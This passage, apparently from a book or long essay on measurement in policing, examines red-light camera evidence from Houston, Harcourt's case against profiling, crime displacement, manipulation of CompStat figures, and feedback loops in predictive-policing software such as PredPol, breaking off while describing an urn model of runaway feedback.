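Houston installed cameras at 66 junctions in 2006 and 2007 and issued about 800,000 tickets. Opponents who thought the cameras were mainly a way to raise money forced a referendum. In November 2010, residents voted 53% to 47% to remove them, against the wishes of the mayor's office and the police department. The city switched them off immediately, then turned them back on briefly in 2011 during a contract dispute.

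The vote gave economists Gallagher and Fisher an unusually good test. Cities choose where and when to install cameras, often in response to a run of crashes, but Houston's voters removed all of them at once. Gallagher and Fisher used police records from 2003 to 2014 to count crashes within 200 feet of each junction. They compared the change at camera junctions with the change at Houston junctions that had similar crash records but no cameras. They also compared it with the change at camera junctions in Dallas, where the cameras stayed on.

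| After Houston removed its cameras | Compared with similar Houston junctions | Compared with Dallas camera junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Side-on crashes | Up 26% | Almost no change |
| All other crashes | Down 18% | Down 28% |
| All crashes | Down 3%, not statistically significant | Down 17%, not statistically significant |
| Crashes with a definite injury | Down 30%, borderline significant | Almost no change |

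The version published in 2020 has nearly the same results. Morel's (2020) summary for the American Economic Association, *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*, reports a 26% rise in side-on crashes and a 19% fall in other crashes. In the appendix to the published version, Gallagher and Fisher (2019) estimate that total crashes fell by 4%, but the p-value is 0.70, so a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

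The total number of crashes hardly changes because side-on crashes make up only about a third of crashes at Houston's junctions. Out of every 100 crashes, removing the cameras would add about 8 side-on crashes and prevent about 13 others. But side-on crashes are more dangerous. In the years before the cameras, about 13% of them caused a definite but non-fatal injury, compared with 7% of other crashes. At those rates, removing the cameras would add about one injury crash and prevent about one, so the change in the mix of crashes gives no reason to expect much change in injuries. The estimated 30% fall in injury crashes, about 26 a year across all the camera junctions, is far larger than the change in mix can explain, and much of it may be due to chance.

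Some of the other estimates are fragile too. When Gallagher and Fisher chose comparison junctions using crash records from before the cameras were installed, the estimated rise in side-on crashes shrank to 10% and the fall in other crashes to 9%, and neither was statistically significant. They calculated that the programme left the city worse off overall, but the margin of error on injuries was wide enough to include a benefit larger than the programme's costs. The Houston data provide no evidence that the cameras reduced injuries, but they don't rule out a reduction.

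### Why other studies find a benefit

Most evaluations favour red-light cameras. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (Cohn, Kakar and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 38 studies and found that cameras were associated with 20% fewer injury crashes, 24% fewer right-angle crashes and 19% more rear-end crashes. *Impact of automatic emergency braking on the benefits of red-light safety cameras* (Hu and Cicchino, 2025) pooled 35 studies for IIHS and found 19% fewer injury crashes and 7% fewer crashes overall. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* summarises an older, much less favourable review by Erke, which found only about 10% fewer right-angle crashes and 40% more rear-end crashes.

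The numbers from a large federal study are closer to Houston's than its conclusion suggests. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) examined 132 camera sites in seven jurisdictions. It estimated that the cameras had prevented 379 right-angle crashes and caused 375 rear-end crashes. Those changes almost cancelled out, so the benefit came from the difference in severity. There were 55 fewer right-angle crashes with a definite injury and 32 more rear-end ones. That is a net reduction of 23 over about 370 site-years (one site-year is one junction with cameras for one year), or about one fewer such crash per junction every 16 years. After putting a price on each kind of crash, the study estimated a net benefit of $39,000 to $50,000 per junction per year.

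The Houston and federal studies both found that cameras replace one kind of crash with another, but their results differ on whether this reduces injuries. Part of the difference probably comes from regression to the mean, which also made the watch list's scores fall regardless of what the police did. If a city puts cameras where crashes have just peaked, crashes there will fall even if the cameras have no effect. San Antonio never had a camera programme, yet crashes at the 66 junctions that were its most dangerous in 2003 fell by about half by 2010, much as they did at Houston's camera junctions. Crashes were falling generally in Texas cities over those years, so regression doesn't explain the whole drop.

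Traffic researchers usually try to correct for this with empirical Bayes, a method the federal study also used. They estimate how many crashes would happen at a junction without a camera by combining its past crash count, K, with the count, k, that a formula predicts from features such as traffic volume.

expected crashes = w·k + (1 − w)·K

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and Gallagher and Fisher object that it is usually tiny at busy junctions. In a Houston study by other researchers, it was about 0.03 to 0.06. Suppose the formula predicts 20 crashes and a junction had 30 in a bad year. With w = 0.05, the method's estimate for the next year is 29.5 crashes. If crashes simply return to 20, the method attributes the 9.5-crash difference to the camera.

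To see how large the bias could be, Gallagher and Fisher simulated 1,000 junctions and gave imaginary cameras to the 50 with the most crashes. The method estimated that these cameras prevented between 6% and 41% of crashes, depending on how much of the crash count was explained by traffic volume. This is a harsh test, because everything in the simulation apart from traffic was random from year to year. A real junction may have 30 crashes every year because of a blind bend that the formula leaves out, in which case its own record should get most of the weight. The dispute therefore depends on how much of a junction's bad record is lasting, which a year or two of data can't show. In Houston, the method implied that installing the cameras had cut crashes by 5% or 30%, depending on the sample, and that removing them had also cut crashes, by 6%.

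Some evaluations also leave out many of the crashes that cameras might cause. Gallagher and Fisher note that the other Houston study counted rear-end crashes only if the police had blamed excessive braking, which excluded about 90% of rear-end crashes. Two evaluations in Chicago counted only crashes with injuries, and side-on crashes are over-represented among those.

Regression to the mean cannot explain a finding based on removals, however. IIHS's *Turning off red light cameras costs lives, new research shows* (2016) reported that the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes rose 30% in cities that switched their cameras off. The underlying study, *Effects of turning on and off red light cameras on fatal crashes* (Hu and Cicchino, 2017), compared citywide death rates. Gallagher and Fisher think that measure is too coarse, since fewer than 2% of Houston's crashes happened at camera junctions.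 It would be hard for so few junctions to change a citywide rate by 30% unless the cameras also made drivers more careful elsewhere.

Location may account for some of the rest. The federal researchers found the largest benefits at junctions with many right-angle crashes relative to rear-end ones. In Houston, 82% of the camera junctions in Gallagher and Fisher's comparison were on frontage roads, which run alongside highways. Gallagher told Morel that cameras could work at junctions where side-on collisions are frequent year after year.

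The evidence that red-light cameras reduce right-angle crashes and increase rear-end crashes is fairly strong, but the size of the injury benefit is much less certain. Cohn and colleagues judged only 5 of their 38 studies to have a low risk of bias, and the estimated fall in right-angle injury crashes tended to be smaller in studies that allowed for regression to the mean. A 20% cut in injury crashes is probably too optimistic for a typical programme, though a city that chooses its junctions carefully might achieve it. The increase in rear-end crashes may also shrink. Hu and Cicchino estimate that it would fall from 21% to 13.5% if every car had automatic emergency braking.

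Speed cameras have less of this problem because they act directly on a cause of injury. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025) estimated their effect using the gradual introduction of 2,000 cameras in New York City. Over the seven months after a camera was installed, collisions fell by 30% and injuries by 16%.

### Harcourt's argument against profiling

A traffic camera records every driver who passes it, but police who use a profile or a risk score choose whom to watch, and they usually give more attention to groups with higher offending rates. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that this can increase total crime, even when the police are right about which group offends more.

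Harcourt assumes that the police have a fixed budget, so every hour they spend on the profiled group is taken from everyone else. He also assumes that people offend less when they expect the police to catch them. Offending should therefore fall in the profiled group and rise among everyone else. His last premise is that the profiled group may respond less to enforcement, perhaps because its members have fewer legal ways to earn a living. If the difference in response is large enough, total offending increases.

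Suppose the police in a town of 5,000 spend one hour a year on each resident. In one group of 1,000 people, 10% offend, and among the other 4,000, 4% do, so the town has 260 offenders. The police then profile the smaller group, moving 400 hours to it from the larger one. Offending falls from 10% to 9% in the smaller group, which means 10 fewer offenders, but rises from 4% to 4.5% in the larger group, which adds 20. The town now has 270 offenders. The policy still looks sensible to the officers, because a search in the profiled group is twice as likely to find an offender.

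The profiled group responded less to each hour of policing than everyone else did, even though its offending rate changed more, falling by a full point. Each of its members received an extra 24 minutes of police attention, while everyone else lost only 6 minutes each. It took 40 extra hours to deter one offender in the profiled group, but withdrawing 20 hours from everyone else was enough to produce a new one.

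Harcourt measures responsiveness by *elasticity*, the percentage by which offending falls when enforcement rises by 1%. If e is a group's elasticity, p the share of its members who offend and h the hours the police spend on each member, then for small changes

offenders deterred by one more hour = e·p / h

In the example, e is 0.25 for the profiled group and 1.25 for everyone else, so an hour deters 0.025 offenders in the first group and 0.05 in the second. Group size does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel out. Even a small rise in the offending rate of a large majority can add many offenders, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi stressed in his review of the book, but when a fixed number of hours is moved, a larger majority also loses less enforcement per person, so its offending rate rises less.

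The formula also shows that Harcourt's condition is too weak. Harcourt wrote, in a passage that the criminologist Peter Moskos quotes in another review, that if the profiled group has the lower elasticity, profiling it "will probably increase the overall amount of crime in society". But the profiled group also has more offenders to deter. With offending rates of 10% and 4% and equal attention at the start, its elasticity would have to be less than 40% of everyone else's for moving the first hours to increase crime. If its elasticity were 0.25 and everyone else's were 0.5, moving 400 hours would deter 10 offenders in the profiled group and add 8 elsewhere.

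The danger grows as police move more hours to the profiled group, because each additional hour achieves less there. A force that wanted only to maximise successful searches would keep moving hours until searches in both groups succeeded equally often. At that point p is the same in both groups but h is higher in the profiled one, so even with equal elasticities, the last hours moved will have increased crime. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same general point about causal effects, that an extreme intervention can do less good than a moderate one.

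The argument also requires that the people who receive less attention notice, which is doubtful when they lose 6 minutes a year. The offences in the two groups must be about equally serious, since ten fewer shootings would outweigh twenty more thefts. The example also counts only deterrence, but imprisoning more people from the group that offends more would prevent some crimes they would otherwise have committed. These conditions give some support to Moskos's judgement that the argument is intriguing "but more as theory than as practice".

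Economists have replied that the fault lies in how the police profile. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (published online in 2018) argues that profiling is always efficient if the police implement it properly. In one sense this has to be true. A force that knew how each group would respond could always choose to treat them equally, so its best choice could never be worse than equal treatment. In the example, it would move hours towards the larger group. Not all economists disagree with Harcourt about the mechanism, though. In *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing* (2002), Nicola Persico had already worked out conditions under which making the police treat two groups equally would reduce crime.

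The difficulty with the reply is that police can observe how often searches succeed but not how many offences an extra hour would deter. A risk score like Chicago's also does not measure how much police attention would lower the risk. Harcourt faces the same difficulty. He concedes in *Against Prediction* that data on police searches do not measure how offending differs between groups or how it responds to policing, so they cannot show whether profiling on the highways raises or lowers crime. In *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, Harcourt (2006) likewise found no empirical evidence that racial profiling works in counterterrorism and no solid theoretical reason to expect it to.

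Harcourt also argued in *Minority Report* (2011) that even if the threat of punishment does not change offenders' behaviour, profiling will still damage the jobs, families and social prospects of the people it singles out. This is a different harm from the one the police set out to reduce.

### Whether crime moves when patrols do

In Harcourt's argument, some people stop offending and different people start. Enforcement can also lead the same offenders to offend somewhere else, which criminologists call *displacement*. A force that judges its patrols by recorded crime on the patrolled streets could report success even though the city as a whole was no safer.

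Displacement can also mislead evaluators. Suppose two neighbouring streets have 50 burglaries each, and a patrol on one pushes 10 burglaries onto the other. The patrolled street now has 40 and its neighbour 60. An evaluator who uses the neighbour as a comparison will conclude that the patrol prevented 20 burglaries, when it prevented none. If the patrol instead makes offenders more cautious on both streets, burglaries fall on the comparison street too, and the evaluator will underestimate the benefit.

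There are hints that red-light cameras lead some drivers to avoid camera junctions and make drivers more careful at other junctions. Gallagher and Fisher estimated that traffic at Houston's camera junctions rose by between 0% and 18% after the cameras went off, which could mean that some drivers had been avoiding them, but none of the estimates was statistically significant. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Cost-benefit analysis from 132 red-light camera treatment sites* (2010) reports that, in the federal study, right-angle crashes fell by 8.5% at junctions without cameras in the same jurisdictions. This suggests that drivers became more careful in general. The federal researchers were wary of this result because rear-end crashes at those junctions barely rose, although more braking should have caused some.

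Older evidence mostly suggests that police patrols do not simply push crime into nearby areas. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2006), by David Weisburd and colleagues, studied crackdowns on street prostitution and drug dealing in two parts of Jersey City, New Jersey. The trade did not simply shift to the surrounding blocks, where conditions tended to improve. Offenders may depend on a particular place for customers, or feel unsafe working elsewhere. *Hot Spots Policing of Small Geographic Areas Effects on Crime* (2019), by Anthony Braga and colleagues, reviewed 65 studies of patrols concentrated on small high-crime areas and found that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer.

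*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), by Christopher Blattman and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, with different results. The researchers and the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to doubled patrols, better municipal services such as street lighting, both, or neither. Crime fell only modestly on the treated streets, and some of it, especially property crime, appeared to move nearby. The researchers could rule out a fall of more than 2% to 3% in total crime. Murder and rape appeared to fall by about 5% across the city, although that estimate was less certain. Displacement is a more serious objection to patrols against theft than to patrols against violence, because a thief can steal from a car on the next street, while a violent argument outside a bar may not happen anywhere else if an officer interrupts it.

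## How people respond to being measured: evasion, altered records and perverse incentives

In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, people with their own aims interfere with the measure, or with whatever connects it to the harm. By contrast, a thief who moves to the next street to avoid an officer may leave the crime figures accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where people already have a reason to work against the measure, as a tax evader does when software chooses whom to audit, from cases where the authority creates that reason by attaching a reward or penalty to the measure. They call the second kind a cobra effect.

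In the first situation, the measure is vulnerable because part of it is unrelated to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is the unrelated part. This is much like the watch list's score, except that somebody else can now exploit X. Suppose a risk score counts anonymous tips, and a man phones in false tips about a rival. The rival's score rises although he is no more dangerous than before, and a police force that visits its highest scorers will visit him.

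In automated policing, offenders can change what a system detects, and officers can change the records it uses. Commanders can pressure officers to produce particular figures, and vendors can influence how their customers measure success.

### Offenders who know the rule

Computer scientists call the offender's problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat it as a game in which the rule-maker moves first. It publishes a rule, f, that accepts or rejects people according to their features, x. Each person can then change x to some other set of features, y, at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person whom the rule would reject will change if some acceptable y satisfies

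c(x, y) < 2

The rule-maker wants its decisions to be right about people as they were before they changed anything. Because it must commit to a rule first, it should choose the one that will work best after everyone has responded.

Suppose a tax office audits any café that declares less than 60% of the sales typical for its size. Nearly all honest cafés declare more than that, and evaders would otherwise declare less. An audit costs the owner $3,000 in penalties or accountants' fees, and each extra percentage point of declared sales costs $200 in tax. An evader who would have declared 50% can reach the cut-off for $2,000, so he declares 60% and escapes the audit. Every other evader who would have declared more than 45% does the same, because the extra tax is less than $3,000.

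The tax office could anticipate this and raise the cut-off to 75% of typical sales, which is more than those evaders can afford to report. But an honest café with 65% of typical sales would then have to accept an audit or pay tax on sales it never made. If it pays, the outcome counts as a success in the model, because the office has audited the evaders and left the honest owner alone.

Hardt and colleagues proved that when costs have a simple form, as they do for the cafés, an efficient method can get as close as anyone likes to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. The rule-maker also has to know the costs, which can differ from person to person. An evader with a clever accountant may reach 75% cheaply when an honest owner cannot. *Strategic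 Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers the more realistic case in which the rule-maker knows neither people's original features nor what it costs each of them to change.

Rules based on features that are hard to fake stay effective longer. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing its link to malicious software defeats the message's purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their assumptions about how hard it is for spammers to change each feature were partly wrong.

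Keeping the rule secret is a less reliable defence, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who estimate the rule from what happened to others and act on that estimate. Honest people can also guess wrongly, and may spend money or effort changing a feature that the rule ignores.

Software makes evasion easier in that it applies the same rule everywhere, so a trick that works for one café works for all of them. A human inspector might distrust a café for reasons its owner could not guess. But software can also check hundreds of features, and faking them all may cost more than paying the tax.

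### Rewards for the wrong thing

Cobra effects get their name from a story about colonial India, in which British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The evidence for the story is very weak, and Manheim and Garrabrant, who use the name, call the episode "supposed".

A bounty on rats in French-ruled Hanoi is much better documented, thanks to the historian Michael Vann. In 1902, with plague spreading, the colonial government began paying people one cent for each rat they killed. It accepted severed tails as proof, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*. Officials then started noticing live rats without tails, because rat catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the animals to breed. Vann presents this as a form of resistance to colonial rule, according to the review of his book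 in World History Connected. People exploited the bounty, but it is harder to say whether it left the city with more rats than it would otherwise have had.

Police departments can reward good figures with promotions and assignments. According to the policing scholar Malcolm Sparrow, many departments still concentrate on falls in reported serious crime, the share of crimes solved, response times, and counts of arrests, tickets and stops. An officer or commander can improve most of these figures without making anybody safer.

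CompStat, which the New York police introduced in 1994, made crime figures much more important. Precinct commanders had to answer for the mapped figures in their areas at regular, often combative meetings. CompStat was not automated policing, since people made the decisions, but departments later fed the same kinds of records into prediction software.

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) reports that more than a hundred retired New York captains and higher-ranking officers told two criminologists that pressure to reduce crime every year had led some supervisors to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, and officers with quotas for arrests and summonses sometimes planted drugs on innocent people. As a result, the department's figures understated serious crime and overstated some minor crime.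 A later audit, commissioned by the department, confirmed that officers had downgraded crimes.

Downgrading crimes can get people hurt. In 2002, New York police recorded a series of sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as trespassing and other minor offences. Nobody noticed the pattern for two months, while the attacker grew bolder. The pattern came to light only after his arrest, when he confessed and a detective reviewed the precinct's complaints.

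### A national test of CompStat

Stories like this cannot show how common manipulation is. The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse looked for its effects across the United States in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (2020; final version in the *American Journal of Political Science*, 2022).

Eckhouse begins with a model of an officer who can avoid work, make minor arrests, or take on something slow and uncertain, such as a complex investigation. A supervisor checks with probability m and imposes a penalty z on an officer who has nothing to show. An investigation has a probability p of producing results. The officer's payoffs are

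avoiding work: s − mz

minor arrests: g

investigation: l − (1 − p)mz

where s, g and l are what each choice is worth to the officer without any checks. The difficulty is that a stalled investigation looks the same to the supervisor as a nap in the patrol car.

An officer might value avoiding work at 10, an investigation at 8 and minor arrests at 6, with a 40% chance that the investigation succeeds. With no checks, the officer naps. If the expected penalty, mz, is 5, napping is worth 5, and so is the investigation, which risks the same penalty if it fails. Minor arrests are still worth 6. With these values, no level of checking would make the officer choose the investigation. The officer naps while the expected penalty is below 4 and, above that, makes minor arrests despite preferring to investigate, without falsifying anything.

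To test the model, Eckhouse recorded when large American cities adopted CompStat or a similar system. The study covers 47 police departments from 1990 to 2013 and compares each city before and after adoption, allowing for changes that affected all cities in a given year.

| After a city adopted CompStat | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Minor arrests per year, leaving out New York | Up by about 3,600 to 4,000 |
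| Minor arrests per year, including New York | Up by about 20,000 |
| Minor offences as a share of all arrests | Up by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points |
| Share of reported rapes classed as unfounded | Up by 1.6 to 2.0 points, against an average of 6.8% |
| Share of car thefts classed as unfounded | Up by 0.3 to 0.5 points, not statistically significant |
| Share of murders classed as unfounded | Down by 0.6 to 0.7 points, not statistically significant |
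| Serious crimes known to police | No clear change |

The study uses rape figures to test whether police altered records. Police who record a robbery as a theft usually leave no trace in national data, but the FBI publishes the number of reports that departments class as "unfounded", meaning that they concluded no crime took place. Eckhouse argues that classing reports as unfounded is an especially tempting way to reduce rape figures, because many people wrongly believe that false rape reports are common. The test works even if some reports were correctly classed as unfounded, because it assumes only that the true share of unfounded reports would not have jumped just as CompStat arrived.

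Better record-keeping could also have raised the number of unfounded reports, but it should have done so for other crimes too. Eckhouse therefore checked unfounded reports of car theft, where false insurance claims are common, and of murder, which is hard to hide, and found no significant change in either. The contrast with rape is weaker than the article suggests, because it describes the estimates for car theft and murder as about a tenth the size of those for rape, while its own table shows them to be between a fifth and almost a half. The comparison also can't rule out a change that affected only rape cases, such as a new specialist unit with stricter standards of evidence. Manipulation is still the most likely explanation, because journalists have found many cases of it.

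Reclassifying a report as unfounded also counts the case as cleared, so it improves two figures at once. Eckhouse attributes more than half of the apparent improvement in rape clearance rates to this reclassification.

The often-quoted increase of "at least 3,500" minor arrests per city each year, about 12% of the annual total in a typical city, is uncertain. The figure is roughly the lowest of several estimates, but the true increase could be smaller, and the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 7,000. Leaving out New York reduces the estimate by about 80%, because the study counts arrests instead of arrest rates, which gives the largest cities the most weight. The rise in minor offences as a share of arrests barely depends on New York, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

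Cities also chose when to adopt CompStat. Eckhouse found no unusual trend in crime before adoption, and newspapers mostly covered the change as routine modernisation. But a new police chief might have brought in CompStat and a preference for minor arrests at the same time. The method can also mislead if CompStat's effects grow over the years, because it partly compares cities that are just adopting the system with cities that already have it.

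Supporters hoped CompStat would reduce serious crime, but there is no sign here that it did. If departments had been hiding serious crimes on a huge scale, recorded crime should have fallen even if actual crime had not. Either the hiding was modest overall or it was too small to detect within the margin of error, which is about 6,000 crimes per city each year in either direction.

Extra minor arrests can look like a benefit in a department's own evaluations. *Measuring What Matters* points out that departments track reported crime intensively but rarely track the harm done by unnecessary or racially unequal policing, so their evaluations can include the benefits of policing but leave out those harms.

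Measuring complaints against officers can also lead them to make fewer arrests. After a corruption scandal, the Los Angeles police became more accountable to the public from 1998 until late 2002, when the rules were loosened. Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, found that arrests fell by 40% relative to crime during the stricter period and then recovered. Drug and prostitution arrests fell by almost half. Officers called this approach "drive and wave". Arrests by the Los Angeles County sheriff's department, which had a separate command, showed no such change. Anyone using drug arrests to measure drug crime would have concluded that drug crime in Los Angeles had fallen sharply.

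### When a database makes cheating harder

CompStat put more pressure on commanders and let their superiors see more of what was happening. Ahmed, Latif and Vyborny (2021), in *The unintended consequences of accountability*, separated these two effects in Lahore, Pakistan. Under a new system, a receptionist at the police station enters each report from the public in a database, and an officer then decides whether to register it as a crime. Police cannot investigate or make an arrest unless the report is registered. Officers failed to register 74% of the violent crimes and 67% of the other crimes that receptionists had entered.

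After the governing party changed in 2018, its politicians gained influence over police careers, especially in areas that had voted for it. Stations in those areas then registered fewer crimes. Ahmed and colleagues estimate a fall of about 6% for a constituency with an average increase in support for the governing party. Some reports that would have counted as property crimes were instead recorded as lost belongings, which the crime statistics exclude. Staffing and response times stayed the same, so better policing is an unlikely explanation.

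The database had the opposite effect. Registered crime had been flat at each station before the database arrived, and it rose by about a third afterwards. The database also seems to have weakened the effect of political pressure, because an officer who ignored a report now left evidence of it. Both the harm from political pressure and the benefit from the database were greater in poorer parts of the city.

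Automation made it harder for officers to alter the record, mainly because someone else had already written the first version. Most reports still went unregistered, however, and a politician who judged stations by registered crime would have mistaken the improvement in registration for a rise in crime.

### Altered records in prediction software

Altered records can affect where software sends patrols. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 burglaries a year, and the commander of one records 20 of its burglaries as vandalism or lost property. Software that divides 180 patrol hours in proportion to recorded burglaries will give that neighbourhood 80 hours instead of 90. Software that sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded burglaries will give it none. If both commanders hide 20 burglaries, the city's total will be too low but the patrols will be unaffected. The damage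 depends on how unevenly people alter the records and how strongly the software favours places with more recorded crime.

False arrests make a place or person look more dangerous, which is the opposite of what hidden burglaries do. Richardson and colleagues call both "dirty data", along with records from unlawful or racially biased policing. They identified 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used prediction software while under official investigation or court-supervised reform. In nine of them, the software had access to records from the period of misconduct.

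Most of the variables in the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List came from arrest records, including arrests for drugs, weapons and violence. Federal investigators found that Chicago officers had written false reports, some of which led to false arrests and convictions. The list scored 56% of the city's Black men under 30, a group that police had disproportionately stopped unlawfully. It is reasonable to conclude that records tainted by these practices went into the list.

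It is less clear how much false arrests changed the scores. Richardson and colleagues cite an analysis that found that more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, and that almost 70% of that group had high-risk scores. A false arrest cannot explain the score of somebody who was never arrested, so the formula may have been at fault in these cases.

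The evidence for the other two case studies is weaker. The Justice Department found a pattern of unlawful stops, searches and arrests in New Orleans, and Richardson and colleagues think it extremely likely that some of the resulting records reached the city's software. They also describe a high risk of such records reaching software in Maricopa County, Arizona, and in neighbouring areas that share its data. The authorities in both places had disclosed too little for anyone to check.

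None of the three cases includes a comparison of the software's results with and without the suspect records, which would be the most useful test. The cases show that the software had access to bad data, and that in Chicago it probably used that data, but not how many patrols went to the wrong street or how many people received the wrong score.

Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error came to light in 2015, after the department had started working with PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that the software used those records. In an early trial there, it forecast burglary and vehicle crime, so mislabelled assaults would have made little difference to those forecasts. If officers had recorded burglaries as vandalism, the forecasts could have been wrong.

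Prediction software might also give officers a new reason to alter records, but the evidence is weak. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits, so auditors sometimes look for uneven last digits. During the early PredPol trial, the last digits of property-crime counts were significantly uneven in two months in one Los Angeles police division, in one month in another, and never in the third. With this many months, one or two such results could easily be chance. The test also works only when the counts are large. Los Angeles has more than 1,100 small reporting areas, and many would have had only a few property crimes a month, which produces many low last digits even without cheating.

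### Vendors, and machines that cannot take bribes

A vendor whose sales depend on a success rate has a reason to choose a flattering way of calculating it. ShotSpotter's accuracy figure relied on customers to report errors, so it could be too high even if nobody lied. Automation makes it easier to choose such a method because the vendor often controls both the software and the data needed to check it.

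Police departments that buy prediction software may not want to check their crime records. If recorded burglaries fall after the purchase, the commander, the mayor and the vendor can all announce good news, and none of them gains from finding out that officers reclassified some of the burglaries. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that vendors independently verify the police records they use. PredPol left out drug offences and traffic tickets to avoid predictions based on officers' discretion. That removes many incidents that police discover themselves, but it doesn't correct a burglary that an officer recorded as lost property.

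A traffic camera cannot take a bribe or let a driver off because she knows the mayor, which is an important advantage of automated enforcement. But people still decide where to put the camera, which vehicles to exempt and who reviews the photographs, and those people can be bribed. Bribing a traffic officer usually affects one decision, whereas changing an exemption list or a threshold can affect thousands at once.

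The pressure therefore moves to the people who supply the machine's inputs and choose its settings. Whether this is an improvement depends on what those people stand to gain. Lahore's database worked partly because nobody judged the receptionists by the crime rate. If politicians held them responsible for the number of reports, the receptionists might turn victims away.

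## When patrols produce the data that direct patrols

Crime records can mislead prediction software even if nobody alters them, because patrols affect which crimes are recorded. Officers who spend more time on a street usually discover more offences there. If the software counts those discoveries as evidence that the street is dangerous, it will send officers back, and they will discover still more. A cycle in which a system's decisions shape the data behind its next decisions is called a *feedback loop*. This one is a causal Goodhart effect, since the patrols weaken the link between recorded crime and actual crime.

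### PredPol's aftershock formula

PredPol's method comes from earthquake science. An earthquake makes further earthquakes nearby more likely for a while, and burglary is similar because burglars often return to a house or street they already know. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), Mohler, Short and colleagues fitted an earthquake model to 5,376 burglaries reported in part of Los Angeles. The model classed about 13% of them as aftershocks of earlier burglaries, and nearly two-thirds of those aftershocks happened at the same house as the earlier one.

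Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe the version that police later used. It divides a city into boxes 150 metres square and computes a crime rate for each box:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the number of crimes per day that the software predicts in the box at time t. The background rate, μ, depends on how much crime the box had over the past 365 days. The sum has one term for each earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. Each crime raises the predicted rate by θω at first, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers. It has to be below 1, or the chain of triggered crimes might never die out.

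Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or one every 50 days, with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. A new burglary adds 0.02, doubling the rate. This addition shrinks to about 0.007 after ten days and 0.001 after a month. Before each shift, the software ranks the boxes and puts the top 20 in each police division on a map.

The formula doesn't represent the police. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that officers might interrupt a chain of aftershocks and that the model ignores this. The formula also doesn't account for unrecorded crimes, so λ forecasts only recorded crime. This distinction matters much less for earthquakes, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a simple explanation: "you have seismographs everywhere". Police officers are present only in some places, which the software helps choose.

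PredPol also tends to send officers back to the same places. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the boxes on one day's map were on the next day's too, and 62% were on the map 30 days later. Officers who follow the maps therefore keep collecting data from much the same streets. This is not evidence of a feedback loop, because crime itself may stay in the same places.

### Drug policing in Oakland

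In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's published formula to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys can estimate drug use without relying on the police. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics.

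Drug use appeared to be fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the formula for every day of 2011 to see which map squares it would have flagged for extra patrols. It mostly flagged places already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups had similar estimated drug use.

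In this result, bias passed from the records to the patrols without any feedback. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers sent to a flagged square would discover 20% more crime there, and added the extra crimes to the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in flagged and unflagged squares grew wider than in the original simulation.

The 20% increase was an assumption, since nobody had measured how many more drug crimes the extra patrols would find. It also limited the loop's effect, because no square could end up with more than about 1.2 times its original number of incidents. The simulation therefore shows how a loop could start, but not that it would grow out of control.

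PredPol's defenders had other objections. The Markup (2021) pointed out that Lum and Isaac's study did not use the company's actual predictions. PredPol also leaves out drug offences. This is consistent with Lum and Isaac's main point about drug records, but it means their Oakland results do not apply directly to the product.

In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied to several objections, including that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to where drug crimes happen. Lum answered that most drug use takes place indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. This defence is reasonable for possession but weaker for street dealing. Lum also argued that the feedback result does not depend on the map of drug users, because the extra crimes police discover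 would make even perfectly representative records unrepresentative.

### An urn with two colours of ball

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a simpler model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* to work out the long-run outcome of such a loop. In the model, a police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

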